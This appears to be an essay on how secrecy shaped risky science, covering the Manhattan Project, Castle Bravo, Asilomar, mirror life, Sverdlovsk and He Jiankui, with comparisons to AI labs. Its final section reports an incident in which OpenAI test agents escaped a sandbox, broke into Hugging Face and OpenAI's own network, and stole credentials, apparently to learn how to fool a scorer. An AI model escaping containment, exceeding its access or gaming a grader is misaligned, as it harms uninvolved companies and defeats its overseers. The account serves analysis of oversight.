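Very few people could have found a mistake in the calculations. According to Bethe, even Compton never saw them. Bethe gave the public a simplified argument in March 1946, and Time magazine reported that he told a Senate committee that ignition was extremely unlikely. But LA-602 remained classified until 1973, so until then outsiders knew the conclusion but could not see the full calculations.

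By the first test, code-named Trinity, on 16 July 1945, the physicists considered the matter settled. Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the explosion would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was annoyed at first but later decided the joke had calmed people's nerves, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021).

The idea that the bomb's developers accepted a small chance of destroying the world comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan gives it as one in three million, apparently by mistake, which is nine times smaller.

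No known calculation produced either number. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that LA-602 doesn't contain a probability or any way to derive one. When he asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". It isn't certain that Compton said it. Kent thinks he probably did, because Compton seems never to have corrected Buck. Ball notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place.

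If Compton did mean it, the threshold was surprisingly lax. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to about 6,900 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Kent argues that scientists should agree on acceptable limits well before a risky experiment, in debates that include experts with no stake in it.

Around 2000, physicists assessed whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They thought the theory ruled this out, but they also used astronomical evidence to calculate upper limits on the risk. In their first version they described limits as weak as about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Because the paper was open to scrutiny, Kent, an outsider, could criticise this reassurance, and they withdrew it. By then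 the government had approved the experiments, partly because of the original version, and Kent knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. Its planners had expected about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15, equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*. Nielsen (2026) points out in *Which Future?* that the excess alone was about 600 times the explosion at Hiroshima.

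The mistake concerned the fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, the lighter form. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the reaction produces tritium, which fuses readily with deuterium. The designers expected the rest of the lithium, lithium-7, to contribute nothing. But the explosion produced many very fast neutrons, which split lithium-7 and made tritium from it too.

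The designers could have investigated this gap in their knowledge. Physicists at Los Alamos had studied how neutrons react with lithium since the 1940s, a history that Bates and Chadwick (2024) cover in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. An earlier explosion may also have been a warning. *Experiment in Annihilation*, an article from soon after the test, reported that a hydrogen explosion in November 1952 had released more than five times the predicted energy. If that is right, the planners had reason to prepare for a much larger explosion than they expected, even without knowing what might cause it. They could also have foreseen that fallout from a bomb of several megatons might reach inhabited islands.

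The fallout reached the people of Rongelap Atoll, who suffered burning skin and eyes, vomiting and diarrhoea, and in the following weeks skin lesions and hair loss. It also fell on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. Nielsen writes that more than a thousand people had serious radiation exposure, and that the number of deaths is disputed. The Marshall Islands were then a United Nations trust territory administered by the United States, so the islanders had no vote on the programme that put them at risk.

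American doctors treated the islanders under Project 4.1, which also used the accident to study how fallout affects the human body. The National Security Archive reports that the project's staff had orders not to discuss its purpose or findings with anyone who lacked a "need to know". The government could not keep the accident itself secret, because the fishing boat had sailed home with a sick crew. In 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million while denying legal liability.

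Nielsen is glad that the physicists made their mistake about lithium-7 and not about nitrogen. But the nitrogen calculation was also more cautious, so its result was not just luck. The physicists assumed the worst about what they did not know and showed that a reaction in the air's nitrogen would still die out. For the bomb's fuel, the designers relied on their best estimate, in which lithium-7 added nothing. When a worst-case assumption is wrong, the real danger is usually smaller than the calculated one, whereas an error in a best estimate can easily make it larger.

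### Szilard's campaign for silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret because he saw its military uses. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), Szilard realised that fission might make a chain reaction possible when news of fission became public in January 1939. He planned to ask Fermi and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie to keep quiet about it, but a bad cold delayed him. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer all thought of a fission chain reaction independently, within about a week of one another.

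Szilard argued with Fermi for months about withholding results. Joliot-Curie's team refused to withhold theirs and published two papers in *Nature*, on 18 March and 22 April 1939. The April paper showed that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. On 29 April the *New York Times* discussed the possibility of huge explosions, and on the same day German officials held a secret meeting on fission. Szilard's campaign for secrecy needed every capable laboratory to cooperate, and it started after the discovery of fission had made the next steps fairly obvious.

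Silence was easier to arrange once the war had begun. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite and chose heavy water instead, which was scarce. The same year the physicist Gregory Breit organised a voluntary scheme for American journals to withhold papers on fission. The scheme had an unintended effect in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American fission research had vanished from the journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

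Information also got stuck on the American side. Ord recounts how the British sent their latest report on the bomb to Lyman Briggs, then head of the American programme, who filed it away without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. The Americans had spent two years without considering fast neutrons, which a uranium bomb needs, until the British told them.

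### What Congress, Truman and Stalin knew

At its peak the project employed about one American in a thousand, and Ord puts its spending over the last three years of the war at $1.8 billion. Congress approved most of this money without knowing what it was for. The Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and two colleagues told three House leaders about the bomb in February 1944 and Senate leaders that June. The leaders agreed to let the funding pass without the usual questions.

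In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator in charge of a committee investigating waste in war production, asked about a large plant in Washington State. Stimson asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Truman became vice-president in January 1945 and still received no proper briefing. Stimson mentioned the weapon to him on 12 April, the day Roosevelt died and Truman became president, and explained it in detail on 25 April, less than three months before the Trinity test.

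Secrecy kept the project from legislators who could have questioned it, but not from the Soviet Union, the foreign government that most wanted to copy it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, and the young American physicist Theodore Hall passed on information separately. When Truman told Stalin in July that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about the project. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design.

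### Dissent inside the project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had given up its effort, and he asked to leave. In his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", he recalled that a security officer produced a file of allegations that he planned to spy for the Soviet Union. He showed that much of it was false and was allowed to leave on condition that he not tell his colleagues why, so they never heard his argument that the original reason for the work had disappeared.

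In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under the physicist James Franck wrote a report against a surprise atomic attack on Japan. The Franck Report recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. It also predicted that the United States could not keep its discoveries secret for long, and that using the bomb without warning would help start an arms race. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. A few days later a panel of four scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, advised the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

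Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman, which 70 project scientists signed in July. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had first heard the terms of surrender and refused them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels. It went via Compton's office to Groves, who held it until 1 August before passing it to Stimson's office. Truman was still abroad and never saw it. The full text was not published until 1963.

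These scientists had no lawful way to appeal to the public, because even naming what they objected to would have revealed the secret. The officials who handled their objections also ran the project. AI researchers now have more freedom, and in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies publicly petitioned for an international way to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

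### How far the comparison with AI holds

The OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, one of those who signed, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project. Zhao said the physicists thought they might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere and ran the test anyway. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* rightly objects that the worry was about nitrogen, and that the physicists had found good reasons to dismiss it before Trinity. The history is therefore better used as an example of a few insiders settling a question for everyone else, which is closer to how the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* uses it. It is a poor example of people gambling with a danger they could not rule out.

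Konopinski, Marvin and Teller used well-tested laws for how fast hot matter radiates to set a limit on the danger. AI developers cannot yet do the same, because no comparable law limits what a trained model will do in a new situation. Forecasts of rare failures, like those of Jones and colleagues, extrapolate from a model's past behaviour. In that respect, a developer predicting what a model will do is more like the designers of Castle Bravo, who made a reasonable estimate but relied on an untested assumption.

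A developer can still assume the worst, as the physicists did, for example by supposing that an agent will try to leave its test environment and checking whether the network would stop it. This works only for dangers someone has thought of. The physicists had the same limitation, as the reservation at the end of LA-602 shows.

The bomb also differs from AI in its purpose. It was built to cause mass harm, and Ball puts the dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki at 150,000 or more. AI companies mostly build products for ordinary work, and when something goes wrong they usually defend themselves by saying they did not intend it. Ord adds that today's new technologies are not appearing on the brink of total war, and that companies may develop them instead of governments. This affects who can give permission. Roosevelt, who knew about the Manhattan Project and could have stopped it, was at least elected,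 whereas a company's directors have no mandate from the people their model might harm. However, a government can send inspectors into a company, and nobody independent could inspect the Manhattan Project.

The war was also the strongest argument for secrecy, but that argument was weaker than the scientists believed. They were racing against a German bomb, but in 1942 Germany had given up any serious attempt to build one. Because each side hid its work, the Allies took more than two years to find out. AI companies sell many of their models, which gives them some idea of how their progress compares. The more they keep their best models internal, the more they will have to guess, and a company that overestimates its rivals may take risks to get ahead when it already is.

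## Biology: public pauses and secret programmes

In 1939 Szilard could not persuade every capable physicist to keep quiet about fission. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to stop doing certain experiments, a more demanding request, and their colleagues complied. In 2024 another group asked the world never to build bacteria out of mirror-image molecules. Other biologists worked in secret. A Soviet weapons plant leaked anthrax over a city in 1979, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had edited the genes of two children before they were born.

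### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to combine bacterial genes with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz mentioned the plan at a summer workshop, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object that the hybrid might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that Pollack also complained to his class about people doing "the first, most messy experiments in secret". Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the part of the work that used *E. coli*.

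In January 1973 about 100 scientists met to discuss whether the viruses in their laboratories caused human cancer, and found no evidence that any did. They disagreed about how much risk to accept. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be a small loss if the research helped control cancer. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that the dead could easily be people who had no part in the experiments or the fame they brought.

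By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had shown how to insert new genes into bacteria on plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves, and other laboratories were asking for samples. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the requests came from scientists planning the experiment Berg had given up. In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Watson, Cohen and Boyer, published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes this as the first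 voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and one that everyone observed.

### Matching containment to risk

The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Roughly 90 were American and the rest came from 12 other countries. Berg had the final say over the invitations, and nearly everyone he invited was a molecular biologist. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file nothing until the end. Science for the People, a watchdog group whose members included bacterial geneticists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

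On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained negligence and strict liability to the scientists, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up in charge of their laboratories. Fredrickson thinks the prospect made them more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers stayed up all night writing a statement, and the next day only four or five people voted against it. They included Cohen, who objected to approving wording he had not seen, and Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the pause to end without such strict categories.

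The participants' main idea was that the more dangerous an experiment seemed, the stronger the barriers around it should be. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of containment.

| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are small and well understood | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
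| Low | New organisms that should be no more harmful than the originals | No pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that could create airborne droplets |
| Moderate | The result might cause disease or disrupt an ecosystem | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, host bacteria that grow poorly outside it |
| High | The result might do severe harm | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, thoroughly tested hosts |

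The weakened host bacteria, which the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner had promoted at the meeting, were a new kind of barrier because they would probably die if someone carried them out of the building. The participants also agreed that nobody should yet do certain experiments at any containment level, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make harmful products.

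In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines on the same principle. These set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, only one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory, and at EK3 researchers also had to check this by feeding the bacteria to animals. Legislators proposed laws, but none passed. The NIH relied on its funding to enforce the guidelines, since it paid for the vast majority of this research and could stop paying.

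The Asilomar participants wanted protection to be strictest at the start and expected to revise their rules. They prioritised research on whether engineered bacteria could survive in the wild. By 1977 specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to turn into a dangerous pathogen, and at the end of 1978 the NIH substantially relaxed the rules. Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health.

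That doesn't make the pause a mistake. Fredrickson argues that a fair judgement of Asilomar has to leave out the later safety record, because nobody there had it. In 1975 even the experts could not say whether a harm was foreseeable, and many of the experiments that could have helped them find out were the ones they feared. The pause delayed some research by about seven months, and a few years of costly precautions followed.

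### What the organisers left out

The Asilomar agenda did not include biological weapons or commercial profit. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in a secret weapons programme at the time. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg had been horrified to find that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique developed by Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the call for a pause. Cobb thinks that if this had come out, people would have seen the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves as a way of getting rich quickly.

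Berg's defence is that most of the missing subjects, such as gene therapy and modified crops, were far in the future, and that a meeting of a few days had to concentrate on whether the planned experiments were safe. In an email quoted in *spineless again*, a post by the campaign group Biosafety Now, the historian Susan Wright argues that the meeting's purpose was to support an earlier decision to let the NIH develop voluntary controls, and that the organisers therefore had to exclude the most fundamental questions. Berg's defence seems reasonable for gene therapy, but it is much weaker for the patent, which he knew was already under way.

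*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that the meeting's legacy is less its rules than its model of scientists governing themselves. The model's weakness is that scientists decide which dangers of their own work matter. But Berg and his colleagues had published their worries, so others could dispute their conclusions. Residents of towns such as Cambridge, Massachusetts, argued over whether to allow the research at all, which they could not have done if the biologists had settled the matter privately.

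### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed building blocks in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody can make one yet, but some biologists had begun early work towards it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against finishing that work. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) disclosed that the group included researchers who had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and that most of them had at first doubted there was a major risk. They changed their minds for several reasons. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut into the fragments that the immune system uses to detect invaders, and they do not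 reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium could not be infected by the viruses that normally kill bacteria, and could live on nutrients that have no handedness. If it escaped, it might therefore spread through many ecosystems and kill a large fraction of plant and animal species, possibly including humans.

No one has tested that whole chain of reasoning, and nobody could without building the organism. The group still reached a stricter conclusion than Asilomar's, because they did not think containment was enough. A laboratory could make its bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient, but someone else could engineer the dependence away, and the harm might be irreversible. The group recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, that funders refuse to fund attempts, and that governments consider monitoring purchases of some ingredients. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules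 to continue, because these may be useful as long-lasting drugs and chemists can make them without bacteria.

The warning came well before anyone could build a mirror organism, which *The story of mirror life* (2025) estimates will take 10 to 50 years. In February 2025 mirror life was among the main subjects when 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 conference. Kate Adamala, the warning's first author, told Michigan Public (2025) that the scientists of 1975 had discussed combining the properties of different organisms, which was very different from engineering something that does not exist in nature. The 2025 meeting produced 27 "entreaties" rather than holding a single vote as the 1975 meeting had. Each was published if about a tenth of those present endorsed it, and their ideas included rejecting the claim that mirror life is inevitable. The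 entreaties are not binding, but a funder who has read one can no longer claim to be unaware of the concern it raises. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* names the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore among the hosts of further discussions planned by the scientists behind the warning.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but was still making them. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) attributes the leak to maintenance staff who failed to replace a filter in a vent. The filter was there to prevent such a leak, so this kind of harm was easy to foresee.

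The people downwind did not know what they had breathed in, and doctors confirmed anthrax only on 11 April, nine days after the leak. Officials blamed contaminated meat, so posters warned people about uninspected meat, teams burned it at checkpoints, and police shot stray dogs. Medical teams also gave preventive antibiotics to patients' households, but anthrax does not spread from person to person, and many victims had inhaled the spores at work. From mid-April, the teams vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people eligible in the worst-hit district. In the fatal cases, symptoms most often began nine or ten days after exposure, and in one case 43 days after. If the military had told doctors about the leak on the first day, the doctors could have offered antibiotics to everyone downwind while most of those who later died were still well.

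The death toll is uncertain because the KGB confiscated the hospital records. In 1988 Soviet doctors reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors. The researchers started from a government list of 68 dead, removed three whose tissue samples did not support the diagnosis, and added an unidentified man. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses who put the toll at about 105 and an article that put it as high as 1,000.

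The cover story fooled some careful people, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who examined the evidence for the CIA and doubted the American claim of a leak. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet doctors to present their account in the United States, and the next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, first to President Bush in private and then in a Russian newspaper. Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, said he had kept silent because nobody had asked him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in '79* (1992).

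Yeltsin gave few details, and Meselson's team had to work out the rest without the hospital records. They found victims through the government's compensation list, gravestones, hospital lists and notes that pathologists had kept from 42 autopsies. They asked families where each person had been in early April, then marked 66 patients on a map. Sixty of them were in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long that began at Compound 19. Farther along the same line, livestock had died in six villages, the most distant 50 kilometres away.

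The date came from army reservists who had fallen ill after attending daytime classes inside the strip from Monday 2 April, but who lived and worked elsewhere in the city. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but seldom did again in April. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days later.

One objection was that a leak from the compound should have made far more people ill close to it than farther away. Meselson and colleagues answered with a standard model of how a cloud disperses. Between 0.3 and 3 kilometres from the source, the dose along the centre of the cloud falls by a factor of 40, but the total dose across its width falls by a factor of only 4, because the cloud is about ten times wider by then. More people are exposed to a smaller dose, so the cases need not be concentrated near the compound.

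Their estimate of the amount released, between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, was less convincing. Wampler and Blanton report that William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons programme, and other experts "hooted" at it, and that American intelligence analysts thought the amount must have been pounds. The amount mattered because a very small release could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allowed.

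Secrecy also protected the programme from the consequences. Yeltsin said he had believed the authorities had scrapped the facilities, but later discovered they had just moved the work. A new plant in Kazakhstan later produced a more virulent strain. In April 1992 Yeltsin promised the victims' families higher pensions, but Wampler and Blanton wrote nine years later that the survivors had apparently never received them.

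### He Jiankui's gene-edited children

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A third child with edited genes was born the following year. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to try to disable *CCR5*, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The fathers had HIV and the mothers did not. Clinics could already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm, so the editing offered the children very little benefit.

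He hid the work from the authorities, but some other scientists knew about it. Michael Deem, his former doctoral supervisor at Rice University in Texas, told the Associated Press that he had been present when some of the parents gave consent. The agency later reported that the American Nobel laureate Craig Mello had learned of the pregnancy in April 2018 and disapproved, but stayed on as an adviser to one of He's companies. Neither man told the public. MIT Technology Review broke the story after finding documents in a trial registry, where He had entered the study only that month.

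Investigators in Guangdong province found that He had forged an ethics approval. He had also arranged for other people to take the fathers' blood tests, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences.

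The children had no say and carry all the physical risk. He Jiankui's slides showed that neither twin had the natural mutation he was trying to copy, and that one still had an intact copy of *CCR5*, so she probably had little or no protection from HIV. CRISPR can also cut DNA in the wrong place, or alter only some of an embryo's cells. People without working *CCR5* are more vulnerable to severe illness from West Nile virus. Some of these effects might not appear for decades, and the girls could pass the edits on to their own children.

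The children's identities should stay private, but this makes it hard for independent doctors to check their health, and He Jiankui's account never passed a scientific journal's review. In 2022 the Chinese bioethicists Qiu Renzong and Lei Ruipeng proposed a dedicated centre to look after the children's health. China had already made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo. The law took effect in March 2021 and carries up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases.

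### Finding the danger in time

Mertz and He Jiankui both told colleagues what they were planning. Mertz did so at a workshop where strangers were free to object, and one stranger's objection reached Berg before the experiment took place. He Jiankui chose whom to tell, and those who objected did so in private. The outcome depended on whether someone who disapproved had an effective way to object. In 2018 nobody had a confidential way to report illegal or unsafe gene editing. An expert committee of the World Health Organization recommended creating one in 2021.

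The evidence that openness leads to better treatment of victims is weaker, because none of the epidemics that biologists feared in 1975 is known to have happened. The Asilomar participants did recommend that laboratory heads explain the hazards to staff beforehand, plan for emergencies and monitor workers' health with blood tests. Such plans would have been valuable at Sverdlovsk, but nobody knows how well they would have worked in California.

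These cases cannot show that secret work causes more accidents, because the secret projects that become famous are the ones that went wrong or came to light. A laboratory that worked in secret, harmed nobody and closed would not appear in any history. The cases are much better evidence of what happens after an accident, when the people who know the cause have reasons not to tell the doctors.

### Publishing a danger can teach it

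Berg's letter and the mirror-life warning were both available to anyone who wanted to cause a catastrophe. Any microbiologist could learn from the letter which experiments its signatories feared most. The mirror-life warning came with a 300-page technical report, and *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, summarised that report for general readers on the day it was released.

In 2011, biologists argued fiercely over whether to publish the methods two teams had used to alter the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods out. Supporters of publication replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and supported publishing both papers, though its members were divided over one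 of them. Both appeared that year.

Scientists can warn about dangerous research without explaining how to do it. Berg's readers needed to know which kinds of experiment to stop, and this knowledge did not make the experiments much easier. With mirror life, the idea itself is part of the danger, but others had already raised it in print, and anyone tempted by it would face at least a decade of expensive work, which gives funders and governments time to respond. The case for publishing is much weaker when a reader could act on the information within a week, as with some of the results that AI companies now withhold.

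Scientists can also set conditions for sharing dangerous material, though the early evidence for this approach is discouraging. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at the NIH, was reluctant to send out samples of hybrid viruses unless the recipients acknowledged the hazards and agreed to take precautions. Watson, whose laboratory wanted the samples, listed ways he could force Lewis to hand them over. The NIH later adopted written agreements of the kind Lewis wanted, but Fredrickson notes that some researchers broke them.

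### When the laboratory is a company

Writing in 2004 about disputes such as those over stem cells and modified crops, Berg thought a conference like the one he helped organise in 1975 would end in stalemate, partly because economic self-interest was now involved. The biologists of 1975 also cared about being first and about their careers, but scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it. A company can profit from an AI model without telling outsiders it exists, by using it to write code or train the next one.

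AI companies also have no equivalent of the NIH. The 1976 guidelines worked without a law because one funder could withdraw money from most of the laboratories that broke them. Frontier developers get their money from customers and investors, who may reward a company that keeps going while its rivals pause. A voluntary pause would need some other way to penalize developers that broke it, and a way to detect them.

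Cobb argues that a technology should be debated before it becomes commercial, and that for AI it is too late. He is probably right that the debate is harder now. But governments tightened the regulation of medicines and aircraft long after both had become profitable, often because people had died. Mirror life is easier to restrict because nobody sells mirror bacteria and the useful molecules can be made without them. The closest parallel in AI would be an agreement never to build a particular kind of system that no company depends on yet.

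He's experiment resembles the work of a start-up more than that of a large developer. He had private money, a small team and a review process he could fake. A frontier developer has more staff who might object and usually has its own safety reviewers, but those reviewers work for the company whose product they are reviewing. An outside reviewer who checked the documents directly with their supposed signatories would have caught the forged approval.

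An AI accident could in one respect be harder to reconstruct than the one at Sverdlovsk, even though no AI company has the KGB's power to seize a hospital's files. Meselson's team could work from graves, dead sheep and an airport's wind records, none of which Compound 19 controlled. When an AI agent damages someone else's computers, the victim may have logs of the attack, but the record of what the agent was told to do, and what it did before reaching those computers, is usually on the developer's servers.

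## The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems over a weekend. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, but the company did not yet know which model had carried them out or who was running it. OpenAI, which held the rest of the record, announced on 21 July that the intruder was a group of its own models that had got out of an internal test.

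### The test and the models

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. To see the most its models could do, it had switched off some of the safeguards in customers' versions, including filters that block dangerous hacking. The agents had to work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct connection to the internet.

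According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal-only research model did most of the hacking. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model that also took part. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few employees used it. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called it a "pre-release model", but a week later the company added that it had never intended to release the model.

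OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that 700 of these agents joined the attack.

METR and Redwood also corrected OpenAI's first account of the motive. OpenAI had said in July that the models were looking for the test's solutions. The investigators found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the tasks properly, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The attack could not have raised any agent's score, because OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer.

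### From the first sightings to the technical report

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time an OpenAI team notices. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. On-call staff let the test continue. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity brings down an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
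| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19–20 July | A new alarm leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion. |
| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledges its role in public. |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that the agents also used accounts on four other services. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report. |

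Hugging Face later estimated that the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, using software that sorts security alerts with a language model. It shut the intruder out and reported the matter to law enforcement. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the attack only after the FBI knew about it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

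By then the agents had started attacking OpenAI's internal network, where they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. This activity set off the alarm of 19 July, which had no obvious link to Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection the next day, when its responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, Hugging Face might still have traced the attack on it to OpenAI, because the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its evidence, but it would have taken longer.

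OpenAI did not name the four other services on 28 July. Its August report named Modal, a cloud computing company, where the agents had taken over a customer's application. Modal said its platform was not compromised. The report called another affected company only "Organization 1".

None of these companies or their users had agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Hugging Face's staff worked around the clock, and the company advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The agents also copied some private data into public datasets. OpenAI's own customers lost no data. Scientific American judged the disclosed damage to be limited, which seems right, though OpenAI's arrangements did nothing to limit it.

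*AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* criticizes both OpenAI's poor protections and Hugging Face's vulnerable production database. The criticism of Hugging Face is fair, because a company that processes strangers' files should expect attacks. Hugging Face's lapse may affect who pays, but it does not excuse OpenAI, which had a duty to contain its models regardless of how well other companies defended themselves.

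### What OpenAI knew, and who knew it

In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents on a shared internal service, and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said which team this was or whom the team told.

On 27 June the on-call security staff traced an alarm to an ExploitGym test. They found agents using the same service both as a message board and to move through the network. They advised that the test could continue.

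The agents' activity overloaded the service, which failed late on 4 July. Responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and told the software's maker about the flaw. The tests restarted on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

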